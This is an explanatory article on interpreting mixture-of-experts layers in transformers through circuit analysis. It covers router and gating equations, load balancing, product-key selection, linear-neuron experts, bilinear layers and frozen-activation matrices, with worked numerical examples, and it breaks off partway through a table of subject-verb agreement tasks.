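# Interpreting mixture-of-experts layers in transformers through circuit analysis

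## Mixture-of-experts layers and circuits: the concepts needed

A mixture-of-experts layer is a component of a neural network that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. A small network called the router, or gating network, scores the experts and selects which ones to run. Developers of large language models use these layers to increase a model's size without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each input. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) puts the share of parameters active on any one input at 2 to 15%.

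*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Mixture-of-experts layers are of particular interest to this field because most of their parameters can be ignored for a given word once a researcher knows which experts ran on it and how much weight each one had. What remains may be small enough to examine.

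### The transformer around the layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. This vector, the residual stream, runs through the whole model. Each block of the model has an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer. Both layers take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

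Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, whereas the feedforward layer works on each token separately. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the feedforward layer's simplest form:

FFN(x) = W_2 · ReLU(W_1 · x)

The matrix W_1 produces one number for each hidden unit, or neuron. The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W_2 then converts the result back to a vector of the stream's width. Many models use a smoother function, such as GeLU or SiLU, instead of ReLU.

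A normalization step rescales the vector before each of the two layers. Elhage and colleagues omit this step from their equations because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling factor. That factor varies with the input, so an exact account of a model must include it. Below, x is the vector after normalization.

### The standard equations

A mixture-of-experts layer puts N parallel networks, E_1 to E_N, where an ordinary transformer has one feedforward network. In the standard form that Lasy and colleagues set out, the router is a single matrix W_r with one row per expert, and it gives each expert a score:

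h = W_r x

A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

g_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

Top-k selection then keeps the k experts with the highest values and switches off the rest. If T is the set of selected experts, the output of the layer is the weighted sum

y = Σ_(i in T) g_i E_i(x)

The gating weights are the vector of coefficients in this sum: g_i for each selected expert, and zero for every other.

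As a small example, suppose that the residual stream has two dimensions, the token is x = (2, 1), there are four experts, and k = 2. Let the rows of W_r be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 1). Each expert is a single neuron with a ReLU. Expert 1 takes the dot product of the token with (1, −1), which is 2 − 1 = 1, and adds 1 × (1, −1) to the output. Expert 2 takes the dot product of the token with (0, 2), which is 2, and adds 2 × (0, 1).

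| Expert | Score | Softmax value | Gating weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.644 | 0.644 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | not computed |
| 4 | −1 | 0.032 | 0 | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.644 · (1, −1) + 0.237 · (0, 2), or about (0.644, −0.170), which is added to the residual stream.

Some models differ from the standard form in their details. In the models of *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), the router rescales the selected values so that they add up to one again. Here that would give 0.731 and 0.269, and the output would be longer but point in the same direction. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that the router can also make one selection for a whole sequence or document instead of one per token. Selection per token is common and is the case that matters here.

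### Load balancing

Nothing in these equations makes the router use all of its experts. An expert that happens to do well early in training receives more tokens, improves faster than the others and then receives still more. To counter this, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017), which introduced the sparsely gated layer, used two such penalties. One grows with the square of the load's coefficient of variation, a measure of how unevenly examples are spread across the experts. Either penalty alone gave about the same model quality as both together, while a model with neither was much worse.

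A later version of the penalty, which *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open model of that name, describes, multiplies for each expert the fraction f_i of tokens that it receives by its share P_i of the routing probability:

L = N · Σ_i f_i P_i

With one expert per token, L equals 1 when tokens and probability are spread evenly across the experts, and N when a single expert receives every token with probability 1. The OLMoE team trained a model with and without this term. Without it, training and validation loss were higher, and most experts in the first mixture-of-experts layer stayed almost unused, "dead weights" that took up memory.

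The penalty has its own drawback, since it pushes the model to use all experts about equally whether or not that suits the text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that a method without the penalty gave better performance and a more even load in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Methods of this kind change the selection of experts directly. In *ExpertMuon-Compass*, the router adds a bias to each expert's value when picking the top two. After every training step, an expert's bias rises by 0.02 if the expert received less than its equal share of tokens and falls by 0.02 if it received more. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) nevertheless calls the penalty the dominant approach for large models.

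Both methods matter for interpretation because the experts selected for a token depend not only on its content but also on a pressure, unrelated to meaning, to use every expert. When a method adds a bias to the selection, the experts that run are not always the ones with the highest scores.

### From a few large experts to very many neurons

The size and number of experts vary widely between models. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open-weight example, has 8 large experts per layer and runs 2 of them on each token, so about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active. Later models use more, smaller experts. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active. The model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) selects 8 out of 128 and adds one shared expert that runs on every token regardless of the router. *Tying the Loop* (2026) counts 128 experts per layer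 in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) cites other recent model families with mixture-of-experts layers, including gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next, Gemma 4, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

There are only 28 ways to choose 2 experts from 8, so an analyst could in principle examine every combination. Choosing 8 from 128 gives about 1.4 trillion combinations, even without counting differences in gating weights. That is too many to examine individually, so an analyst needs some way of telling which combinations resemble each other.

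In the most extreme designs, each expert is a single neuron. Xu Owen He proposed one such layer, PEER, in 2024. Schug's layer also has single-neuron experts, but without the usual nonlinearity. The largest models in his study activate less than 0.1% of their feedforward parameters on each token.

### Circuits, and the example of attention

In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network's computation that accounts for some of its behaviour. One can draw it as a graph whose nodes are model components and whose edges are the connections through which they affect one another. Barez and colleagues trace circuit research to the 2020 "Circuits" programme of Chris Olah and colleagues, which treated networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Elhage and colleagues also use the word more narrowly, for a product of weight matrices that takes a vector from one place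 in the model to another. Of the two senses, the narrow one carries over to mixture-of-experts layers.

Their analysis of attention is the model for doing so. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head for token i is

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where A_ij is the weight with which token j counts for token i. The expression has two separable parts. The matrix A, the attention pattern, determines which tokens the head moves information between, and it depends on the query and key matrices through the product W_Q^T W_K, the query-key circuit. What the head moves, and how it enters the receiving stream, depends on W_O W_V, the output-value circuit. The pattern is a complicated, nonlinear function of the text. The output-value circuit is a fixed matrix.

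To study the two separately, Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns forced in. If the model has only attention layers, and normalization is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Freezing, in this sense, means holding a nonlinear quantity at the value it took on one input so that the rest of the computation becomes linear.

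In one-layer models, this allowed Elhage and colleagues to read behaviour from the weights, including behaviour that looks like a mistake. A single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because separate matrices set where the head attends and what it predicts. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, one fully expanded output-value matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression, whose algorithm is fully understood but too large for anyone to keep all of it in mind.

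The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The matrices inside a head have low rank for their size. A head of width 64 has an output-value matrix of rank at most 64, even when the residual stream has thousands of dimensions. A rank-one matrix is a product w_out w_in^T of two vectors, and it multiplies w_out by the dot product of the input with w_in. A single neuron without its activation function is a rank-one matrix.

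### Why feedforward layers are harder

The same treatment fails for ordinary feedforward layers because they apply an activation function to each neuron separately. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues. Mixture-of-experts layers have the same problem, since their experts normally contain an activation function too. The Solar Open report compares its model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that the SiLU activation function is the only component they all share.

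The four-expert example shows how a layer can select the same experts for two tokens but process them differently. A second token, x = (1, 1.5), gives scores of 1, 1.5, −2 and 0.5, so the router again selects experts 1 and 2, and expert 1 has a gating weight of 0.30. But expert 1's neuron now computes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so expert 1 adds nothing to the output. The gating weights do not show this change. A full-sized expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and each of them can switch on or off in this way.

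Most neurons in language models appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Polysemanticity makes it hard to interpret neurons one at a time, which would work if each neuron were monosemantic and responded to a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains polysemanticity by superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features have to share them.

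Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks trained on artificial data. With five features to store in two dimensions, and features that were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was present only rarely, the network stored more of them, at first by putting pairs of features in opposite directions. If one feature is stored as +1 on a line and another as −1, a read-out for the second gives −1 when only the first is present, and a ReLU turns that into zero. The two features cancel only when both are present at once, which seldom happens if they are rare. In the same experiments, a purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions. The nonlinearity that makes the network harder to analyze with linear algebra therefore also helps it store more features. It is much less certain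 how far these results carry over to real language models, as the researchers stress.

A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer vector z with only a few nonzero entries, and then reconstructs x from it:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here σ is a function that keeps z sparse, for example by setting all but the largest entries to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. Ideally, each entry of z corresponds to one feature. A related remedy is to train a replacement layer that imitates a layer of the existing model but is easier to interpret. Schug objects that replacement layers take a lot of compute to train and often match the original imperfectly, so an explanation of the replacement may not hold for the model itself.

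The gating weights of a mixture-of-experts layer give a sparse description of the layer's activity, and a researcher can record them without training anything. In Schug's parallel with attention, the router corresponds to the query-key circuit because it sets up the computation, and the experts correspond to the output-value circuit because they carry it out. The parallel is exact only if the experts are linear. Whether each expert has a recognisable topic is disputed, but the parallel does not depend on it. A circuit analysis of such a layer should determine which linear map the layer applied to a given token, why the router assembled that map, and whether the model's output depends on it.

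## Linear experts: the exact circuit each token receives

When the experts are linear, the whole layer reduces to one matrix once the router has made its choice, so no approximation is needed. Schug designed a layer of single linear neurons with this property and called it sgatlin, short for sparsely gated linear neurons.

### How the layer computes its output

Let z be the token's vector after normalization (x in the earlier equations). Neuron i has two learned vectors of the same length as z, an input vector w_in,i and an output vector w_out,i. The layer computes

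g = product-top-k(W_key W_query z)

sgatlin(z) = Σ_(i: g_i ≠ 0) g_i w_out,i (w_in,i · z)

The matrix W_query compresses z into a shorter vector, the query, which has 128 entries in Schug's language models. W_key turns the query into scores. The product-top-k operation combines these into one score per neuron, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. The result is the vector of gating weights. This router uses the scores directly, without the softmax that a standard router would apply, so the gating weights need not add up to one.

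The dot product w_in,i · z measures how strongly the token points in the neuron's input direction. Multiplied by the gating weight, it determines how much of w_out,i the neuron adds to the output. Each neuron is the rank-one matrix w_out,i w_in,i^T, so z can move outside the sum:

sgatlin(z) = M z, where M = Σ_i g_i w_out,i w_in,i^T

The effective circuit M is a weighted sum of rank-one matrices, one for each selected neuron. After training, the input and output vectors are the same for every token and only the gating weights g change, so a researcher who has recorded g can compute M.

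Take z = (2, 1) and suppose that the router selects neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 has input vector (1, 0), output vector (0, 1) and gating weight 0.5. Its dot product with z is 2, so it adds 0.5 · 2 · (0, 1) = (0, 1). Neuron 3 has input vector (1, 1), output vector (1, 0) and gating weight 0.2. Its dot product is 3, and it adds 0.2 · 3 · (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). The output is (0.6, 1.0). The two rank-one matrices, with their weights, are

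0.5 · [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + 0.2 · [[1, 1], [0, 0]] = [[0.2, 0.2], [0.5, 0]]

and multiplying this matrix by (2, 1) gives (0.6, 1.0) again. Each entry has a known origin. The top row comes entirely from neuron 3, which adds up the two input coordinates and writes the result to the first output coordinate. The 0.5 comes from neuron 1, which copies the first coordinate to the second.

The full layer consists of several such units in parallel, which Schug calls channels. Each channel has its own keys and its own pool of neurons, but all channels use the same query. The layer adds their outputs, so its effective circuit is still a single matrix, the sum of the channels' matrices. Schug's language models have 16 channels that select 8 neurons each, for a total of 128 active neurons per token.

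### Selecting neurons with product keys

A straightforward router would store one key vector per neuron and take the dot product of every key with the query. With N neurons and keys of length d, this requires N · d multiplications per token. When the experts are tiny and very numerous, that is far more computation than running the few experts the router selects.

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of this work by building each key from two parts. The N neurons are arranged in a square grid with √N rows and √N columns. Each row and each column has a sub-key, and a neuron's key is its row's sub-key followed by its column's. The router compares the first half of the query with the row sub-keys and the second half with the column sub-keys. A neuron's score is the sum of its row score and its column score. To find the k best neurons,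 the router keeps the k best rows and the k best columns, computes the scores of the k² neurons where they cross, and takes the k highest.

In the following grid of nine neurons, k is 2 and the numbers in brackets are the row and column scores.

| | Column 1 (4) | Column 2 (3) | Column 3 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (5) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Row 2 (2) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Row 3 (1) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The router keeps rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2, computes only the four sums in the upper left, and selects the neurons with scores 9 and 8. These are the two highest scores in the grid, and the shortcut always finds the top k. If a neuron's row is not among the k best rows, at least k other rows have higher scores, and in each of them the neuron in the same column has a higher total. At least k neurons therefore have higher scores than the original neuron, so it cannot be in the top k. The same argument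 holds for columns.

There are 2√N sub-keys of length d/2, so comparing them with the query takes √N · d multiplications. Scoring the candidates takes at most another k² · d, for a total of about (√N + k²) · d. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, or about a million entries, Lample and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation by a factor of about a thousand.

Schug's router compares each sub-key with the whole query instead of splitting the query, so each sub-key is as long as the query. In his largest configuration, each channel has a 112-by-112 grid of neurons, so the router computes 224 dot products for 12,544 neurons, adds 64 pairs of scores and keeps 8 of the sums. His printed code omits the body of the selection function, but he describes a neuron's score as the dot product of the query with a key specific to that neuron, which implies that the score is the sum of the neuron's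 row and column scores.

Neurons in the same row of the grid tend to be active together, because a high row score raises the score of every neuron in the row. This is why both winners in the example are in row 1. Schug measured how often pairs of neurons were active on the same token in a small model trained on children's stories, and found that neurons were more likely to be active with others that shared a sub-key. An analyst should therefore not conclude that two neurons have related functions just because they are repeatedly active together, since they may simply be in the same row. Training could also place related neurons in the same row, and then the grid would help the analyst. EleutherAI, a research group, found some support for this in replacement layers that select their units with product keys. These layers were slightly more interpretable than the usual kind, and their units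 fell into natural groups, although the usual kind performed better beyond a certain size.

Over 128 stories, between 97 and 99% of the neurons in each layer of Schug's small model were active at least once. Their use was uneven, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.58, where 0 would mean that all neurons were active equally often.

### From memory slots to linear neurons

The layer of Lample and colleagues was a memory rather than a set of experts. Each key led to a fixed vector v_i, and the layer returned a weighted sum of the vectors it selected. The token affected the selection and the weights, but not the vectors themselves. The design performed well for the compute it used. On news text, a 12-layer transformer with one such memory reached a perplexity of 15.6, against 16.0 for a 24-layer transformer of the same width without one. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty when it predicts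 text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, replaced each fixed vector with a single neuron and called the layer PEER, for parameter efficient expert retrieval. An expert in PEER computes

e_i(x) = σ(u_i · x) v_i

where σ is an activation function such as ReLU or GeLU. PEER has several retrieval heads, each of which makes its own query and selects its own k experts. All heads choose from the same pool. He compared this to assembling a small feedforward network afresh for every token out of a shared stock of neurons.

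He tested the layer with 1,024² experts, 8 heads and 16 experts per head, so PEER also ran 128 neurons on each token. With a training budget of 2 × 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the best PEER model reached a perplexity of 16.45 on the web-text dataset C4, compared with 18.31 for the best dense model, 17.12 for the best mixture-of-experts model with 128 large experts, and 17.36 for the best product-key memory. In a separate test, increasing the number of experts from about 16,000 to a million, with 128 active throughout, lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64. Activating more neurons also lowered perplexity, with diminishing returns. He replaced only the middle feedforward layer of each model and left the others dense.

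Schug replaced all of them with his layer, which changes PEER in several ways. He removed the activation function from the neurons and the softmax from the gating weights. He also gave each channel a separate pool of neurons, whereas PEER's heads share one. A neuron in sgatlin therefore has at most one gating weight per token, while two PEER heads can select the same expert, whose total weight is then the sum of their gating weights. Removing the activation function matters most for interpretation, because an activation function can switch off a selected neuron without changing its gating weight. Without one, a selected neuron contributes exactly g_i w_out,i w_in,i^T z, whatever the sign of w_in,i^T z.

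### What "linear" means here

"Linear" in the layer's name describes the neurons, but the layer itself is linear only when g is fixed. If an analyst records the gating weights for one token and uses them for every other input, the layer becomes the matrix M. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs.

In the running model, however, the gating weights depend on z as well. If a neuron's row and column scores add up, its gating weight is itself a dot product of the token with a fixed vector. Write r_i for the sum of the neuron's two sub-keys, multiplied by the transpose of W_query. Then g_i = r_i · z, and for as long as the router selects the same neurons, the layer computes

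sgatlin(z) = Σ_i (r_i · z)(w_in,i · z) w_out,i

The token now enters twice, and the map is quadratic.

Let r_1 = (0.25, 0) and r_3 = (0, 0.2), which give gating weights of 0.5 and 0.2 at z = (2, 1). For the doubled token (4, 2), the gating weights become 1.0 and 0.4, and the dot products with the input vectors become 4 and 6. The output is (2.4, 4.0), four times the original, whereas the fixed matrix M would have given (1.2, 2.0). Doubling the token also doubles every score, so their order and the selection stay the same. In an actual transformer, the normalization step before the layer keeps the length of z roughly constant, so the layer does not receive a doubled token. The example doubles it only to show the second factor of z.

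That second factor matters for small changes, which do occur. Suppose that an earlier layer had raised the second coordinate of the token slightly, to z = (2, 1.1). Neuron 3's dot product rises from 3 to 3.1, and M predicts 0.62 for the first output coordinate. But the gating weight rises too, from 0.2 to 0.22, and the layer's actual output there is 0.682. The output has gone up by about four times as much as M predicts. M is an exact record of what the layer did to this token. It is not a guide to what the layer would have done to a slightly different one, for which an analyst also needs the derivative of the gating weights:

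J = Σ_i g_i w_out,i w_in,i^T + Σ_i (w_in,i · z) w_out,i r_i^T

The first sum is M, and the second is the token's effect on its own gating weights. In the example, J is [[0.2, 0.8], [1.0, 0]], and its top right entry is four times that of M.

A larger change in z can alter which neurons are selected. At the point where one neuron replaces another, their scores are equal and generally nonzero, so the output jumps as one neuron's contribution replaces the other's. Selection and multiplication are both nonlinear, so the layer as a whole is not a linear network. The toy-model finding that purely linear networks never store more features than dimensions therefore does not rule out superposition in this layer.

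### Comparison with ReLU and bilinear layers

By contrast, an ordinary ReLU layer without bias terms is linear when its selection is fixed. It computes W_2 D W_1 z, where D is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The matrix W_2 D W_1 is the same for all inputs with the same pattern of active neurons, and doubling z doubles the output. A ReLU layer also has no jumps, since a neuron's contribution has already shrunk to zero when it switches off. In this respect, it is closer to linear than sgatlin is. But its pattern covers every neuron in the layer, with no fixed limit on how many are on.

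Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, used this comparison to argue for a different kind of layer. He wrote the hidden part of a feedforward layer as m(x) ⊙ (W x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and m(x), the modifier vector, determines how much of each neuron's value passes through. In a ReLU layer, m(x) consists of ones and zeros. The only general way to find it is to run the nonlinear layer and see which neurons come out positive, which is the computation that the analyst wanted to explain. A bilinear layer computes

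(W_1 x) ⊙ (W_2 x)

so its modifier vector is W_1 x, a linear function of the input. Each output is then a sum over pairs of input coordinates, x_j x_k, with fixed coefficients W_1,ij W_2,ik. These coefficients form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes the whole layer for every input.

As long as the selection stays the same, sgatlin is a bilinear layer. The vectors r_i are the rows of W_1, the input vectors w_in,i are the rows of W_2, and the output vectors convert the result back to the width of the stream. Unlike an ordinary bilinear layer, sgatlin has a selection step that keeps only a few terms of the sum. Fixing the gating weights as well as the selection treats r_i · z as a constant. The analyst can then study a matrix instead of Sharkey's tensor, but loses the information about which properties of the token determined the gating weights.

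Sharkey wanted to extend the transformer-circuits framework of Elhage and colleagues to feedforward layers, which they had left out. For a model with one attention layer and one bilinear layer, he expanded the output into separate terms. The bilinear layer multiplies two factors, each of which can come directly from the token's embedding or through an attention head, so it contributes four kinds of term. At the time, the evidence that bilinear layers performed well came from models of about 120 million parameters. In those models, they did at least as well per parameter as ReLU and GeLU layers but slightly worse than SwiGLU, a widely used variant that applies an activation function to one factor.

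### How large the circuits are

Schug's published code sets each model's size with a single number, which he varied from 2 to 8. At 8, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each sgatlin layer has 16 pools of 12,544 neurons, or 200,704 in total. The router selects 128 of these neurons, about 0.06%. The effective circuit is therefore a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of rank at most 128. The 128 pairs of vectors and their gating weights contain the same information as the matrix's million or so entries in about a quarter of the space, so an analyst does not have to write out the full matrix.

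This may not have been the largest sgatlin model in the comparison with other layers. Sixteen layers of that size have about 6.6 billion parameters in their neurons alone, but Schug says his models have at most 4 billion. The next smaller setting, with 160,000 neurons per layer and a stream of 896 dimensions, comes to about 4 billion. It also has 128 active neurons per token, so the limit on the rank is the same.

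Because the circuit has low rank, at least 896 independent directions in a stream of 1,024 dimensions have no effect on the output while the gating weights stay fixed. The gating weights depend only on the query, which has 128 entries for all channels together, so any two tokens with the same query receive the same circuit. To explain a router's choice, an analyst has to account for 128 numbers rather than 1,024. That is still a lot, and none of them is guaranteed to have a meaning on its own.

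### Performance at equal compute

Schug notes that earlier attempts to make architectures more interpretable typically lost performance or did not scale. He therefore compared sgatlin with other feedforward layers at four compute budgets on SlimPajama, a text dataset of 627 billion tokens. Within a budget, all models used the same number of training FLOPs, so larger models saw fewer tokens. Comparing the best model of each type shows which layer performs best at that budget, without favouring any one model size.

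Schug reports the result as curves. He writes in the abstract that sgatlin improves perplexity across the budgets, but in the discussion he calls its performance competitive, which is the safer reading. He chose the learning rate and similar settings on a dense SwiGLU model and used them for every layer type, so if the tuning favoured any layer, it favoured the dense one. The mixture-of-experts baseline had 16 experts per layer and ran 2 of them. Recent large models have 128 or more, and the results in He suggest that using more, smaller experts works better. It is therefore an open question whether sgatlin would match the mixture-of-experts layers now in use.

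Schug's ablation changed one part of the layer at a time. The standard version reached a perplexity of 18.19, while versions with an activation function on the neurons reached between 20.64 and 21.09, 13 to 16% higher. With PEER's router in place of his own, perplexity was nearly the same, at 18.30. Leaving out the activation function thus makes the effective circuit exact and also improves the model most. Sgatlin already multiplies two functions of the token, which makes this result less surprising than it would be if a feedforward layer's power came from its activation function. An activation function may also waste some of the router's selections. If the router picks a neuron and a ReLU then sets it to zero, one of only 128 places contributes nothing, whereas a linear neuron with a negative value can subtract its output vector. The ablation does not test this explanation.

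Models that use equal FLOPs can still differ in running time. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large dense matrices, but sgatlin has to fetch 128 pairs of vectors from scattered places in memory for every token. Schug acknowledges that his comparison does not translate directly into training time on current hardware. Sgatlin also needs a lot of memory, since it must store all the neurons even though very few of them run.

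Going by the dimensions in his code, the router at the largest setting needs about 590,000 multiplications per token in each layer, and the selected neurons need about 262,000. The experts are so small that choosing the neurons takes more than twice as many multiplications as running them, even with product keys. A dense SwiGLU layer for a stream of the same width needs about 7.9 million.

All of these results come from one single-author preprint, published in June 2026. The circuits Schug interpreted come from a much smaller model than those in the performance comparison, with four layers and a 256-dimensional stream. The derivation of the effective circuit is algebraic and holds for any model with this layer, regardless of scale. The performance results do depend on scale, and they need confirmation from other groups and on larger models.

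## Nonlinear experts: freezing the activations to get a linear circuit

Most large models have nonlinear experts, so an analyst who wants a single matrix has to freeze part of each expert as well as the gating weights.

### The frozen-expert formula

Many current models use experts of the SwiGLU type, which have three weight matrices each. For a token z, expert e computes

E_e(z) = W_down,e [SiLU(W_gate,e z) ⊙ (W_up,e z)]

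Each neuron computes a gate value a and an up value b, which are the dot products of the token with the neuron's rows of W_gate,e and W_up,e. SiLU(a) is a · σ(a), where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The neuron's activation, SiLU(a) · b, scales the neuron's output vector in W_down,e.

The up value is already linear in the token. The analyst therefore runs the model once, records SiLU(a) for every neuron in the selected experts, and puts these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D_e. With D_e held fixed, the effective circuit is

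M = Σ_e g_e W_down,e D_e W_up,e

where the sum runs over the selected experts. A shared expert adds one more term of the same form.

Take z = (2, 1) and a single selected expert with a gating weight of 0.5 and two neurons. Neuron A has gate row (1, 0) and up row (0, 1), and writes to the first output coordinate. Neuron B has gate row (0, −1) and up row (1, 0), and writes to the second. Their gate values are 2 and −1, so the SiLU factors are 1.762 and −0.269. The activations are 1.762 · 1 and −0.269 · 2, and the layer's output is (0.881, −0.269). The frozen matrix is

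M = [[0, 0.881], [−0.134, 0]]

and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives the same output.

The method also works on whole models. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) froze the SiLU factors, the normalization and the attention patterns of several open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The resulting matrices reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit precision. These models were all dense. A mixture-of-experts model would also require freezing the gating weights, but the algebra is otherwise the same.

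### An exact matrix, but not a small one

With its SiLU factor frozen, each neuron is a rank-one matrix, like the neurons in Schug's layer, but the number of neurons that run is different. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the expert sizes of three open models, which give the following totals.

| Model | Neurons that run on each token | Width of the residual stream |
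|---|---|---|
| sgatlin, largest published setting | 128 | 1,024 |
| OLMoE | 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | 4 × 1,408 + 5,632 (shared) = 11,264 | 2,048 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 × 14,336 = 28,672 | 4,096 |

The rank of M cannot exceed the number of active neurons or the width of the stream. In sgatlin, the number of neurons is the tighter limit. In the other three models, the stream width is the tighter limit, because there are at least four times as many active neurons as stream dimensions. Even a single expert as wide as the stream can fill every dimension. SiLU is exactly zero only when the gate value is zero, so almost every neuron in a selected expert contributes at least a little. The matrix for one token in one OLMoE layer has about 4.2 million entries. Only 8,192 SiLU factors and eight gating weights are specific to that token, though this is still far more than sgatlin's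 128 gating weights.

A matrix of full rank can still act mostly along a few directions. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors along one of its principal directions. The stable rank of his whole-model matrices was very low, and their leading directions often corresponded to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". The other directions can still matter when the stable rank is low. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 1 has a rank of 1,001 but a stable rank of 11.

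### What the frozen matrix leaves out

M contains the value of the SiLU factor but doesn't show what in the token produced it. In the example, neuron A depends completely on the first input coordinate, but the top left entry of M is zero, which suggests that this coordinate has no effect on the first output coordinate. If the first input coordinate fell from 2 to 0, the SiLU factor would be zero and neuron A would add nothing, while M would still predict 0.881. Suppose the first coordinate represents French text and the second represents nouns. Neuron A then responds to French nouns, but an analyst who reads M would conclude that it responds to nouns.

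As with sgatlin, predicting the effect of a small change in the input takes the derivative, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives for a SwiGLU layer as

J_e = W_down,e [D_e W_up,e + diag(d_e) W_gate,e], with d_e = (W_up,e z) ⊙ SiLU'(W_gate,e z)

The first term is the frozen expert. The second is the token's effect on the SiLU factors, which freezing removes. With the gating weight still fixed at 0.5, the derivative in the example is [[0.545, 0.881], [−0.134, −0.072]], so the output does depend on the first input coordinate. But multiplying this matrix by (2, 1) gives (1.97, −0.34), which is not the output. A SwiGLU expert therefore needs one matrix for its output and another for its response to small changes in the input, whereas a single matrix gives both for a ReLU layer without biases.

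Golden acknowledges that his matrices are valid only at the input where he computed them and would be extremely different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are tokens, which take only a limited number of values. That is true of the first layer, but the vector that reaches a later layer depends on all of the preceding text, so it can take a great many slightly different values. In a pilot test, Golden applied a matrix frozen on a phrase like "The Golden Gate" to unrelated prompts in three models, and each continuation turned to the bridge. Such a matrix evidently carries some information that is usable on other inputs, although steering a model towards a topic is a much looser test than predicting its output.

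Exactness at one token also proves little. For any nonzero z and any output y, the matrix y z^T / (z · z) also maps z to y, and one can write it down without knowing anything about the model. The frozen matrix is more informative because it consists of the model's own weights. But the analyst has to choose what to freeze, and that choice affects which parts of the input the output is attributed to.

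Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, freeze only the sigmoid σ(a), which leaves the product of a and b in place. The neuron is then bilinear, and multiplying its derivative by the input gives twice the correct activation, so they halve the derivative at each such product. Neuron A's activation of 1.762 is 0.881 · 2 · 1. Freezing the whole SiLU factor assigns all of it to the second coordinate, whereas the half rule assigns 0.881 to each coordinate. Both divisions add up to the correct total, so deciding which is better requires an experiment that changes the neurons and observes the model.

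### Finding neuron circuits by freezing

Arora and colleagues ran such experiments on subject-verb agreement. Besides the sigmoid, they freeze the divisor in the normalization step and the attention pattern, so the model's derivatives treat all three as constants. Each neuron's score is

score = Δv · ∂m/∂v

Here v is the neuron's activation, and m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Δv is the difference in activation between a sentence and a counterpart whose subject has the other grammatical number. The score estimates how much the neuron contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb. Computing it takes one backward pass. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, averages the derivative over steps between the two activations, and the paper's version takes ten backward passes.

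The four tasks differ in what stands between the subject and the verb:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

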